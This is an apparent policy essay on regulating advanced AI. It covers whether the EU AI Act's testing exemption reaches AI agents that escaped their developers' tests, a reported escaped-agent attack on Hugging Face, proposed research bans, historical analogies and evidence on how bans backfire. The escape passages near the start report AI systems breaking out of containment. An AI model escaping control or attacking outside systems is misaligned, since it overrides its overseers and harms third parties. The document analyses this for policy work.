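Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, thinks the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. He told Euronews that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer had put an escaped agent into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports his remark and an unnamed Commission official's answer. The official accepted that the Commission will not police tests, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

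The Commission could make other arguments. It told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that a company's internal use of a model might already count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The wording seems to favour Scannell on the escapes themselves. The Act defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use, or using it oneself in the EU, for its intended purpose. Nobody intended an attack on Hugging Face, and both developers are American. The escapes don't fit the exception for real-world testing either, because they were accidents. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. The Commission's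 case looks stronger if a company was already using the model for its own work before it escaped.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for escaped agents. Avoiding such a gap is a good reason to want a different law, but it does not settle what the Act means. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that case-by-case assessment was "not enough for legal certainty" and asked the Commission to clarify its reading quickly. Lagodinsky added that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be so broad.

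A new rule could avoid most of the argument by ending the exemption as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test, whether or not its developer intended this. Ordinary experiments would still need no paperwork, and companies would have a stronger reason to build secure test environments.

### How to check compliance, and what a breach costs

Exempting tests also leaves regulators dependent on what companies choose to tell them. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that lawmakers had learned of the Hugging Face attack "from a corporate blog", as The Next Web reported. According to the same article, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled for months to get access to some of the most advanced models.

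Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office has since sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, MLex reports. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen said in a speech quoted in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

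Companies can also sign a voluntary code of practice as a recognised way to show that they comply. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The code helps a regulator with few staff, but a company that intends to hide something can sign it too.

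The EU punishes prohibited practices more severely than breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice, and 3% of annual turnover for a breach of those duties. Scannell told MLex that the AI Office can impose nothing stronger than a fine and cannot take a model off the European market. That slightly understates its powers, because Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, though the sanction for refusing is again a fine.

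Like the parents in Haifa who arrived late, a company can treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule. Under the 3% limit, a company with €10 billion in annual sales would risk at most €300 million, perhaps less than it could earn by releasing a product months before a rival.

### The case for forbidding the research itself

All these rules assume that AI development should continue under supervision. In October 2025, however, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for such AI and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably. More than 30,000 people had signed by 25 October, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to Mindplex's *The misguided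 crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an essay that opposes the ban.

The statement targets only one capability, superintelligence. It also sets conditions for lifting the ban, so it is closer to a moratorium than to a permanent prohibition. To enact it, a legislature would have to write a rule that inspectors could apply. Inspectors could find superintelligence only after it existed, when the ban would already have failed, so the law would need an earlier trigger. If that trigger were training compute, better algorithms would weaken the rule by letting developers reach the same capability with less compute.

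This erosion is the main reason that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to restrict research as well as training. In *Why a research ban?*, a page accompanying their book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that a single 2017 paper set off the boom in large language models by making it practical to train them on specialised commercial chips. If another breakthrough let people train powerful AI on widely available consumer hardware, governments would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, and would probably fail. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore consider research into more efficient algorithms just as deadly as better hardware.

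They accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking, and that some would share results underground. But they expect a ban on publishing clever new algorithms to deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all companies, leaving the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. Academic funding for the work would also shrink.

The 99.9% is a guess, and how much it matters depends on who the other 0.1% are. O'Donovan and colleagues sent their survey to nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers, and 0.1% of that number is about 100 people. They might achieve almost nothing if they were isolated amateurs with little computing power, but they could achieve a great deal if they were leading researchers working for a government that ignored the ban.

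Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what a fuller regime might look like. Governments would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that could undermine the threshold, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing AI systems. For now, Barnett asks governments only to take steps, such as tracking chips, that would keep this regime possible.

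### Why law struggles to forbid science

Legal scholars who reviewed earlier attempts to forbid research, mostly in biology, found five problems with using law to do this: a national ban doesn't apply abroad, its wording is imprecise, nobody can predict what a line of research will yield, statutes are slow to change, and legislators have motives besides safety. The scholars would reserve bans for extreme cases and make them as narrow as possible. Otherwise, they would prefer norms, codes of conduct and limits on publication.

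Opponents of an AI ban most readily object that research would move elsewhere. Some prominent stem cell scientists moved to countries that welcomed their work, and the Mindplex essay predicts that superintelligence research would move from the West to China, rogue states and criminal groups. The essay also describes creating superintelligent "mind children" as humanity's cosmic duty, which would be a reason to oppose even a ban that worked. An international ban would deal with migration, but agreement is hard to reach even when countries want the same thing. Every nation on record at the United Nations favoured a declaration against cloning people for reproduction, but the effort faltered because they could not agree on whether to ban cloning for medical purposes too.

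Barnett's answer is verification. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. AI chips might suit such monitoring because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Satellite images, electricity infrastructure and supply-chain records could help reveal hidden sites.

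This is a decent reply for large training runs but a much weaker one for research, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret programme. But Barnett concedes that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified laboratories. If AI learns to do the research, interviewing people will reveal far less.

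American attempts to ban human cloning show the risk of wording a ban badly. Legislators introduced bills in at least 26 states, using at least 14 definitions of cloning. The definitions in five states' bills appeared to criminalise the creation of identical twins, yet missed the main technique the legislators wanted to stop. One Californian county's measure against genetically modified organisms defined DNA as a protein.

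A compute threshold avoids this trouble because a number is precise even when it is out of date, but a ban on research into efficient algorithms still faces it. A method that makes training cheaper could help both a hospital building a model to read X-rays and a company pursuing superintelligence. Barnett would ideally restrict only research that increases general-purpose capabilities, but leaves the exact scope open. The drafter would have to define that scope, and researchers would have a strong incentive to describe their work as falling outside it.

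The unpredictability of research also makes it hard to know what benefits a ban would prevent. Scientists studying digestion in 1889 made a discovery that led to insulin, and research that could help someone make a biological weapon may also produce the treatment for it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same uncertainty favors a ban, because nobody knows how many breakthroughs separate today's AI from systems that can build their own successors. The number could be five or one. Which argument is stronger depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is, and principles of legal drafting can't settle that.

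The classic example of legal inertia is the Delaney Clause, a 1958 American law against food additives that cause cancer in animals. Scientists later found that at least half of all chemicals may do so at very high doses, but Congress did not update the law until 1996. The EU has tried to avoid this by requiring regular reviews of its AI Act. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on whether to revise the list of prohibited practices, reached the Council in May. The two new bans became law in July, less than 18 months after the first ones took effect. But legislators can also loosen rules quickly. The law that added the bans also postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems, as WSGR Data Advisor notes.

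Legislators can also use a popular ban as a bargaining chip. Almost everyone supported a ban on reproductive cloning, but some members of the US Congress held up the legislation because they wanted to ban therapeutic cloning at the same time. In AI, the pressure may come more from opponents of restraint. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against it while growing richer and more powerful.

### What happened when the United States controlled cryptography

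The United States restricted cryptography, the branch of computing research that deals with secret codes, for almost half a century. In 1954 the government classified it as a munition. Exporting it without approval became a federal crime, like exporting tanks or missiles without approval, and academics risked legal trouble for working on it with colleagues abroad.

The rule grew harder to defend as more people needed encryption. By the 1960s, companies wanted it for wire transfers. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method, called public-key cryptography, that let two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a shared key. Anyone can lock a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key will open it. Three other researchers turned the idea into a practical algorithm, RSA, and formally published it in 1978. The National Security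 Agency (NSA), the US government's code-making and code-breaking agency, resisted the technology because it made secrets easier to keep. But the knowledge was now public, and the government had lost its near-monopoly on advanced cryptography.

The export controls stayed in place anyway. In the early 1990s, American technology companies had to sell weaker encryption abroad, which hurt their business and left their foreign customers less secure. Activists printed encryption algorithms in books and on T-shirts, and one of them, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program on the internet.

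In 1993 the Clinton administration tried to shape the design of encryption instead. It proposed the Clipper Chip, a device for phones and computers that would encrypt messages strongly but let the police read them with a court order. Technology companies, scientists and civil liberties groups objected that the chip would make mass surveillance easier, and the government abandoned the proposal in 1996.

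The controls also faced constitutional challenges. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper about an encryption algorithm, together with its source code. The State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and obtain an export licence. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal district court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court sided with Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to teach foreign students about encryption. By then the Clinton administration had lifted most restrictions on exporting retail and open-source encryption software.

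These controls weakened exported products, but they could not keep published ideas inside the country. This counts against a ban on publishing AI algorithms, which are just as easy to copy. Such a ban would also face the same constitutional challenge in the United States, although the Supreme Court has never decided the question. The precedent is less relevant to a ban on large training runs, because a company training an advanced model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, whereas Bernstein needed only a computer and somewhere to publish.

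By late 2026, the government was worried that AI might break encryption. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the request was made some weeks earlier. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the companies had told the government that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA has since disputed the reports and said it isn't slowing AI.

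If the reports are right, the request went further than anything in the AI Act, because it restricted research itself. Unlike a written rule, it has no published trigger, exemption or penalty. VandeHei compares the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". A request like this can be made quickly and may work while only a few companies can do the research, but outsiders can't tell whether it is too broad or whether anyone obeys it.

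Anthropic and OpenAI replied with a joint statement on 5 December. They said that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They added that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, so their public commitments limit who can see and use the results but let them continue the research.

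## Testing whether a ban will backfire

Opponents of a ban often predict that it will make matters worse, much as some Americans predict that outlawing flag burning would lead to more of it. They may mean that banning a kind of AI research could provoke people into doing it as a protest, drive it into secrecy, move it to another country, or interest people who had never considered it. Anyone planning a ban needs to know which of these to expect, because a remedy for one may not work for another.

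None of them alone means that a ban has backfired. A rule that half of all researchers evade may still reduce the amount of dangerous research.

| Reaction | What people do | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | Oppose the rule or break it openly because they resent losing a freedom | Resistance grows with the amount of choice the rule takes away, even among people who know exactly what it forbids |
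| Learned evasion | Carry on with what they were already doing, in secret or with new tools | Existing users keep going, but few new people join them |
| Displacement | Move the work to another country, employer or funder | Work falls where the rule applies and rises elsewhere, often with the same people involved |
| Curiosity | Look into the forbidden thing to find out what it is | People with no earlier interest start looking, and stop once they learn the answer |

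Real events are often ambiguous. If downloads of an AI model jump on the day a government announces a ban, they may come from protesters, curious newcomers or regular users saving a copy while they can. An investigator would have to find out which downloaders had used the model before and why each group wanted it now.

A survey can distinguish some of these motives by asking about each one separately. *Vaccination policy reactance* describes an experiment on compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers asked people how likely they were to sign a petition, demonstrate or join a lawsuit against the policy, and in a different question asked whether they would look for ways to avoid the vaccine. A survey of AI researchers could ask one question about signing an open letter and another about moving a project to a private server.

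### What Miami thought of its new detergent

On 1 January 1972, Dade County in Florida, which includes Miami, banned the sale, possession and use of laundry detergents containing phosphates, which pollute water. *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory* (Mazis, 1975) used the ban to test reactance outside the laboratory. Seven to nine weeks after the ban began, interviewers questioned 76 women in Miami and 45 in Tampa, where phosphates were still legal. All were white, English-speaking mothers with middle incomes who had mainly used phosphate detergents in the previous six months. Mazis kept the sample this narrow to make the two cities comparable.

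The women rated their old phosphate detergent from 1 to 11 on seven qualities, such as whiteness and stain removal. Miami women rated it higher on all seven, with an average of about 8.6, compared with 8.0 in Tampa. They were also less enthusiastic about laws against phosphates, although the average answer in both cities leaned towards approval.

The ban seems to have made the forbidden product more attractive, but the two cities may have differed beforehand. The Miami women had also just spent weeks using substitutes that may have washed less well, and Mazis acknowledged that this contrast could have improved their opinion of the old product.

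He put more weight on a comparison within Miami. One leading manufacturer had quickly brought out phosphate-free versions of all its detergents, so 23 of the women could go on buying their usual brand. Another 44 had to switch brands because their manufacturers were slower. The remaining nine had given incomplete answers. Averaged over the seven qualities, the ratings were:

| Miami women | Banned phosphate detergent | Phosphate-free replacement |
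|---|---|---|
| Had to switch brands (44) | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| Kept their brand (23) | 8.7 | 7.9 |

The two groups thought equally well of the banned detergent, but the switchers disliked the replacement. About 71% of them thought that washing without phosphates cost more, compared with 30% of the women who had kept their brand. Nearly a third of the switchers said they now used more detergent per load, while only 4% of the other group did.

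Mazis found no significant difference in how women rated the phosphate-free brands, and concluded that the switchers were reacting to their loss of choice rather than to a worse product. With only 67 women, that check could have missed a real difference in quality. He also noted that the women had already liked their old detergent, which left little room for their opinion of it to rise.

Some households smuggled detergent from neighbouring counties or stocked up before the deadline. Mazis made no prediction about them, because they may already have been especially fond of phosphates. He measured opinions and habits rather than how much phosphate people used in total, so his study is evidence of resentment but not of a backfire.

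In AI, the nearest equivalent of a switcher is a research group that has to drop a familiar method for an approved one. A rule that changes only the dangerous component and lets the group keep its project, data and tools should cause less resentment. A regulator could test a draft rule by asking researchers what they think of both the approved method and the forbidden one. If they mostly complain about the approved method, spending money to improve it may do more good than arguing further about the ban.

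Compulsion doesn't always provoke people, either. *Turning Restriction Into Change* compared a voluntary environmental scheme with two compulsory versions among roughly 110 participants. Reactance averaged 2.13 for the voluntary scheme and 2.28 and 2.51 for the compulsory ones. The differences were in the expected direction but could have been due to chance, and a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

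### Why anger tends to fade

Resentment seems to be strongest before a rule takes effect. *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) reports survey data from 49,674 people and six experiments with 4,629 participants. In both the surveys and the experiments, people reacted more strongly against a planned policy than against one already in place.

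The surveys included European ones from 2005 and 2006 about workplace smoking bans. *Unpopular policies get an easier ride once passed* (Reynolds, 2025) reports that opposition was stronger in countries that planned a ban for the coming year. Opposition dropped considerably in places such as Belgium and Scotland after they introduced one. The team also studied American seat-belt laws and Dutch speed limits (Technical University of Munich, *Why people reject new rules*, 2025).

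In one experiment, 719 people imagined a 30% tax increase on cars, alcohol or meat. Those who read that it was still to come were angrier at the government than those who read that it was already in force. Experiments on vaccine mandates and speed limits had similar results.

Another 600 people imagined a ban on driving to work. Their answers suggest this happens because people think about what they will lose before a rule arrives, but think more about what society gains once it is in place. In a final experiment with 622 people, explaining that the car ban was meant to improve health, safety and the environment made people less angry about it in advance.

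This is the main evidence against the idea that bans provoke lasting revolt, but it has limits. The experiments asked people to imagine a rule, which is different from living under one. The smoking surveys covered real bans, but they included many non-smokers, who lost nothing and got cleaner air. In a survey of researchers whose own work is about to become illegal, nearly everyone stands to lose something. They might lose a specialism that took ten years to build, which is harder to get used to than having to smoke outdoors.

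Researchers' opposition to a ban is probably stronger beforehand than it will be a year later. A government can also explain the ban's purpose early with little effort.

The period before a ban could do more lasting harm in AI than it did in Miami, because hoarded detergent eventually runs out. If a laboratory publishes a model the week before the deadline, it cannot take the model back, and others can copy it indefinitely. A shorter notice period would limit this harm, but sudden bans cause other problems.

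### Instagram users who found a way round

China's government blocked Instagram without warning on 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong. People in mainland China can reach a blocked site only with a tool such as a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through a computer elsewhere.

Hobbs and Roberts (2017), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, collected 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. Anyone who posted after China blocked Instagram must have got round the block. The average number of people posting each day in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, about 53% of the earlier average.

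Some of them may have had a VPN already, but many evidently went looking for one. An app called VPN Express rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. The people who kept using Instagram had received more likes and comments before the block than those who stopped, which suggests that they kept using it out of habit. Hobbs and Roberts roughly estimate that between 8 and 16 million people evaded the block to stay on Instagram.

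The block attracted no new users to Instagram, so it did not produce a "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to hide something makes more people want to see it. But a VPN that gave people access to Instagram also gave them access to other blocked sites. New users from China signed up for Twitter, which the government had blocked since 2009, and began to follow activists and discuss the Hong Kong protests. Views of blocked political pages on Wikipedia also rose.

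Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. The block achieved about half its immediate aim but weakened the government's wider censorship among people who had previously shown little interest in politics. Whether it backfired overall depends on how the government would weigh these people against the half who gave up.

Older blocks can work well, as China's block on Twitter shows. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that the share of internet users who tweeted on a given day was about 65 times higher in Hong Kong, where Twitter was available, than on the mainland, where it was blocked. Mainlanders had good Chinese alternatives, and most had never been regular Twitter users. Hobbs and Roberts argue that gateway effects are most likely when a government suddenly removes something that people use all the time and cannot easily replace. They suggest that Prohibition in the United States may have worked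 similarly. Americans still drank 60% to 70% as much as before, and the bootleggers who supplied them often sold other illegal goods.

For AI, this means that banning tools researchers use every day differs from banning methods that hardly anyone has tried. A researcher who learns to rent foreign computing power anonymously to finish one forbidden project also knows how to start the next one. A ban on a new method doesn't disrupt existing habits, which is a reason to act early, but this has to be weighed against the harmless work that an early ban also stops.

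### How much did Italy lose without ChatGPT?

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023 and lifted the ban four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. Economists used the episode to study programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. A sudden ban on an AI tool is a closer parallel to a ban on AI research than a detergent ban is, although these programmers used AI and were not necessarily building it.

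*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reports the largest estimate, a fall of around 50% in Italian programmers' output in the first two working days of the ban. That estimate measures only the chance that a programmer published a finished software release, which was rare on any given day, and it covers only people who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Broader measures of their output did not change significantly, and the fall in releases disappeared within days.

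Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used a larger sample and found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers got more done during the ban, perhaps because they no longer had to deal with ChatGPT's mistakes. By contrast, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found that output fell by 6.4% overall and by 15.2% among novices.

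| | Four-day comparison (2024) | Sixteen-week comparison (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Measure of output | Whether a person did any productive work that day | Number of contributions that week |
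| Less experienced group | Accounts opened in 2017 or later | Newest quarter of accounts |
| Overall effect on output | None significant | Down 6.4% |
| Effect on less experienced group | Up by about 10% in the first two working days | Down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to capture the effects on software development, which goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. But their own weekly estimates show the biggest fall, 7.9%, in the first week of the ban, so the longer period can't be the whole explanation. The studies' different measures may account for some of the gap. A programmer who still worked every day but wrote less would look unaffected in the four-day comparison and less productive in the other. It is still unclear why one team found novices doing better and the other found them doing much worse, since the difference in measures doesn't explain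 it.

Neither team knows how many Italians got around the ban. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that searches for VPNs surged on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entry points to an anonymous network, rose by about 9% over the week.

Bonabi and colleagues doubted that evasion had distorted their results. They assumed that few people had a VPN in the first week, and the results from that week alone were similar. The surge in searches makes that assumption questionable. If many programmers kept using ChatGPT, the estimates understate the effect of losing it completely.

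Lost output is also different from a backfire. The authority wanted to protect personal data, and OpenAI did respond to the ban, but Italians who reached ChatGPT through a VPN still gave OpenAI their data. Italy lost some work in exchange for privacy, and neither team measured how much privacy it gained.

### Where American stem-cell research went

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but scientists had to destroy human embryos to obtain them. In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. The restriction lasted until March 2009, according to *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015). It was a condition on funding rather than a ban, so scientists could still study newer lines with private or state money.

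*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect by counting the later papers that cited 16 key articles on human embryonic stem cells, and did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the policy affected only stem cells. If the American share of work fell in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was a likely cause.

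Furman and colleagues estimate that American stem-cell research fell 35% to 40% below its expected level. Compared with the rest of the world, American output was about 59% lower than expected in 2002 and 2003, and 29% lower from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, the difference was no longer clear. Output had already dropped sharply in 2001, too early for an announcement made that August to explain the whole drop. They suggest that uncertainty since the 2000 election had discouraged scientists.

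The 25 leading research universities recovered almost completely, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004, which had received about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the work physically separate from anything with federal funding. Scientists who collaborated with colleagues abroad also did better. Their output fell in 2001 but showed no further effect from the policy.

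This is good evidence that research moved to other funders, and some evidence that it moved abroad through collaboration, though citation counts cannot show whether any particular project moved abroad. Worldwide, stem-cell research did not change significantly relative to RNA interference research. This is consistent with foreign laboratories taking up some of the work, but there could also have been a moderate loss that the comparison failed to detect.

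Other researchers doubt that the United States lost ground for long. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* found no decline in the country's relative contribution, and reported that state funding had partly overtaken federal funding. It also noted that the policy may have delayed American work after 2001. The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because a field that falls behind for three years and then recovers will look healthy in an analysis that concentrates on the later years.

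A funding restriction would be an especially poor way to slow advanced AI, because the leading laboratories are privately funded. It would mainly hold back academics, some of whom might take their work to a company that publishes less. A legal ban would cover every funder in the country and leave emigration as the main way to avoid it. To find out whether researchers emigrate, a government would have to choose a comparison field and start recording researchers' employers, co-authors and sources of computing power before it announces the ban.

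Displacement can also be slow enough to make a temporary measure worthwhile. A moratorium meant to give safety researchers three years to catch up has not failed if the restricted research recovers in the fourth year.

### When the harm outweighs the good

Whether these reactions make a ban backfire is partly a matter of arithmetic. All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that 100 dangerous research projects are under way when a government forbids them, and that each creates one unit of danger when people work on it openly. A secret project creates two units because no outsider can check its safety. A project that moves abroad creates 1.5 because the rules there are looser. The danger after the ban is then:

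Danger = 2 × (projects that go secret + new secret projects) + 1.5 × projects that move abroad

| Invented case | Stop | Go secret | Move abroad | New secret projects | Danger (100 before the ban) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban attracts nobody | 60 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 72.5 |
| Ban attracts 20 new projects | 60 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 112.5 |
| Half carry on in secret | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the first case, 40 of the 100 projects survive, and the ban still reduces the danger by more than a quarter. The ban would increase the danger only if it attracted at least 14 new secret projects. In the last case, where projects survive at close to the rate of Instagram use in China, the ban leaves the danger unchanged.

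If nobody moves abroad and nobody new joins, a ban that leaves a share *p* of projects continuing in secret backfires only if hiding makes each one more than 1/*p* times as dangerous. If half continue, the threshold is 2. If research survived a ban as well as drinking survived Prohibition, the threshold would be between about 1.4 and 1.7. If only one project in a thousand survived, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares expect of a ban on publishing new algorithms, it would be 1,000.

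The danger of secret work relative to open work is the hardest number to estimate. It could be below one, because people in hiding may have fewer chips and colleagues, and others cannot build on unpublished results. If it is below one, evasion alone cannot make a ban backfire. A ratio below one is more likely for large training runs than for research on algorithms, where a small group loses less by working in secret.

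A regulator can't count secret projects directly, but it can estimate a ban's effect across a range of plausible numbers. If the ban reduces the danger for nearly all of them, the prospect of evasion is a weak reason to reject it. If small changes in the assumed number change the result, the regulator needs better evidence or a narrower rule.

### Are AI researchers drawn to forbidden work?

The people who learn to evade a ban or move their work elsewhere were mostly doing that work already. Protest can bring in a few more, as when activists printed encryption algorithms on T-shirts. The claim that a ban would attract many new researchers depends largely on the ban making people curious about the work.

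The best-known experiments are in Hsee and Ruan's *The Pandora Effect* (2016). In one, 54 students came to a laboratory and saw some pens, supposedly left over from an earlier study, that could give an electric shock (Association for Psychological Science, *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*). Half of the students knew which pens would shock them, and the other half knew only that some would (Scientific American, *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good*). Left alone, the students who did not know clicked more pens and received more shocks.

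In another experiment, according to Pacific Standard's *Aren’t You Dying to Know What This Story Is About?*, 53 students sat in front of a computer screen showing 48 buttons marked "nails", "water" or "?". The unpleasant sound was fingernails on a chalkboard. Hsee and Ruan again found that uncertainty made people explore more, and they got the same result with photographs of repulsive insects. Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* reports that people who satisfied their curiosity also felt worse overall.

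The experiments did not forbid the students to do anything, whereas the gods forbid Pandora to open the box in the familiar version of the Greek myth. The experiments compared people who knew what would happen with people who didn't, so they show that uncertainty attracts people but not that prohibition does. A ban could have this effect only if it made people less sure of what the forbidden research contains. A published rule that explains what it prohibits and why should leave most people no more uncertain than before.

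Secrecy is more likely to arouse curiosity. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in common encryption and restricted access to the details, they told other cryptographers that there was something to find. This is useful even to someone who isn't curious, because months of searching are easier to justify when a weakness is known to exist. The companies may still have been right to withhold the details, but they could not announce that they were doing so without giving that clue.

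Hsee and Ruan consider their findings particularly relevant to scientists, whom they describe as a highly curious community. Hsee also asked, in remarks published by Chicago Booth, whether people study things like weapons of mass destruction partly to satisfy their curiosity, without enough attention to the risks. The experiments don't answer that question. AI researchers who work for intellectual reasons may well be more curious than the average student, but they are already curious about powerful AI. A ban would backfire in this way only if it made them more curious than they would have been without it.

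The effort involved is different too. Clicking a pen takes a second, and so does downloading a forbidden model or opening a leaked paper, so curiosity could plausibly make all three more common. Training an advanced model takes months, a team and thousands of chips, so few people will do it, and risk prosecution, just out of curiosity.

A little forethought also seems to curb curiosity. When Hsee and Ruan asked people to predict how they would feel about their choice, those people clicked fewer pens and were happier overall, according to Medical Xpress (2016). A laboratory could similarly have researchers write down what they expect to happen, and how they would feel about it, before they start a risky experiment.

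No one seems to have tested the curiosity argument directly on AI researchers. A test would be fairly easy to run. An experimenter could offer researchers a list of papers, mark some at random as subject to a proposed ban, and give a full summary of only half of those. If researchers mainly opened the restricted papers that had no summary, curiosity would be the likely reason. If they opened restricted papers more often even when they knew what was in them, resentment of the ban would be a better explanation.

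Until someone runs such a test, the curiosity argument is a weak objection to a published ban on large training runs. It is a stronger objection to secret restrictions and to rules against reading or downloading material already in circulation.

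## Making safe design the expected practice

People often evade a rule that interrupts something they do all the time, as Instagram users in China did. Another approach is to change researchers' habits, so that they test a model for dangerous behaviour as routinely as they check that the code runs. To build this norm, advocates can show researchers what most of their colleagues do and approve of, choose a messenger they respect, present safety as part of good engineering, and ask them to commit to it in public. Psychologists have tested several of these steps, but in studies of electricity use and showering rather than AI research.

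### What the neighbours use, and what they approve of

In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) studied 290 households in San Marcos, California. The researchers read the electricity meters themselves and left notes on people's doors. Each note gave the household's recent use, the neighbourhood average and some tips for saving energy. The researchers also drew a face on half the notes, chosen at random: happy if the household had used less than average, sad if it had used more.

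| Households and message | Daily use before (kWh) | Daily use in the week after the first note (kWh) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above average, told the average | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average, told the average and given a sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average, told the average | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average, told the average and given a happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

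Heavy users of electricity cut back, but light users who learned only the average began to use about 9% more. Schultz and colleagues explain that people treat the average as a standard and dislike departing from it in either direction. Light users who also saw the happy face, a sign that others approved of their low consumption, had only a small increase, which could have been due to chance. Light users who saw only the average were still using more at the final reading, about four weeks after the first note.

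Every household got a note, so there was no group without one to compare against, and some of this change may have been ordinary drift. A family that uses very little electricity one fortnight will often use more the next. Drift can't easily explain why the happy face made a difference, since households were chosen at random to get one. But the researchers compared each group with its own earlier use, and did not directly test the difference between light users who got a happy face and those who didn't.

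Better evidence came later from Opower, a company that sent similar reports to millions of homes and compared those homes with others that got none. Looking back on their experiment, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2018) put the average savings at 2% to 5%. In one large trial, the effect halved when the reports stopped, but the households still used less energy than those that had never received any reports.

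An AI campaigner could easily repeat the mistake with the light users. Suppose a survey finds that the typical laboratory tests a new model for two weeks before release. A laboratory that tests for six weeks may decide it can safely stop at two, unless the survey also shows that other researchers admire the longer tests.

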